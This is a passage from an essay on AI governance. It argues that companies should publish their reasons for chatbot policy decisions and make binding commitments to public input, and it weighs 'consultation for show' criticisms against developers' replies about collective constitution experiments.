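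Publishing reasons for refusals is a much smaller step that a company could take immediately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests that Anthropic promise always to ask Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to say publicly if it overrides either. The same promise could cover members of the public. For the medical rule, the chatbot company could record that 1,400 people wanted a plain answer without advice to see a doctor, and that it kept the advice as the default because some symptoms need urgent treatment, but let users turn it off. It should name the manager who made the decision and say when she will review it.

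A company that gives written reasons still has control, but people can dispute its reasons if they are specific. For example, a doctor could respond by suggesting that the chatbot mention urgent symptoms only when a user describes one.

### Consultation for show

Companies may consult the public because it makes them look democratic. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reviews several efforts to bring more people into AI training and objects that people provide input but "are not empowered to influence the final configuration of language models". One of these efforts collected preferences from 1,500 English speakers. Another, Google DeepMind's STELA project, paid 44 people well and gave them time to debate in small groups.

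Developers have some good replies. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* admits that a few developers set most of the values and that the public has little opportunity to weigh in, which a company trying to claim a mandate would be unlikely to write. Anthropic's researchers also trained a real model on the public's principles and published the harmlessness ratings on which that model did slightly worse, and a publicity exercise would not have required any of these steps. Both companies described their work as early research, and binding a commercial product to the first attempt would have been reckless. Ovadya and colleagues likewise warn that taking on too much at once can backfire.

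These replies work better for the first experiments than for what came later. Anthropic showed in 2023 that it could train a model on public principles, so it cannot defend a constitution written in 2026 by saying that nobody knew how to do this. OpenAI funded outside teams to design public input in 2023, ran its own study in 2025, and in 2026 still reserved approval for its staff. Companies may have good reasons to keep decisions internal, including risks that participants cannot see. But a company that has settled on advisory input should say so, instead of presenting each consultation as a step towards something more democratic.

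Motives matter less than the charge implies. Abiri does not think Anthropic acted in bad faith, and a participant whose proposal is dropped is no better off if the staff were sincere but busy. Participants can reasonably ask for a commitment made before the results are known. For example, the chatbot company could announce that if most of a briefed random sample wants the chatbot to list free clinics, it will add the list within three months unless it publishes a specific safety reason not to. That would be an L2 commitment on one narrow question. If the company is unwilling to promise this, it should tell people before they take its survey.
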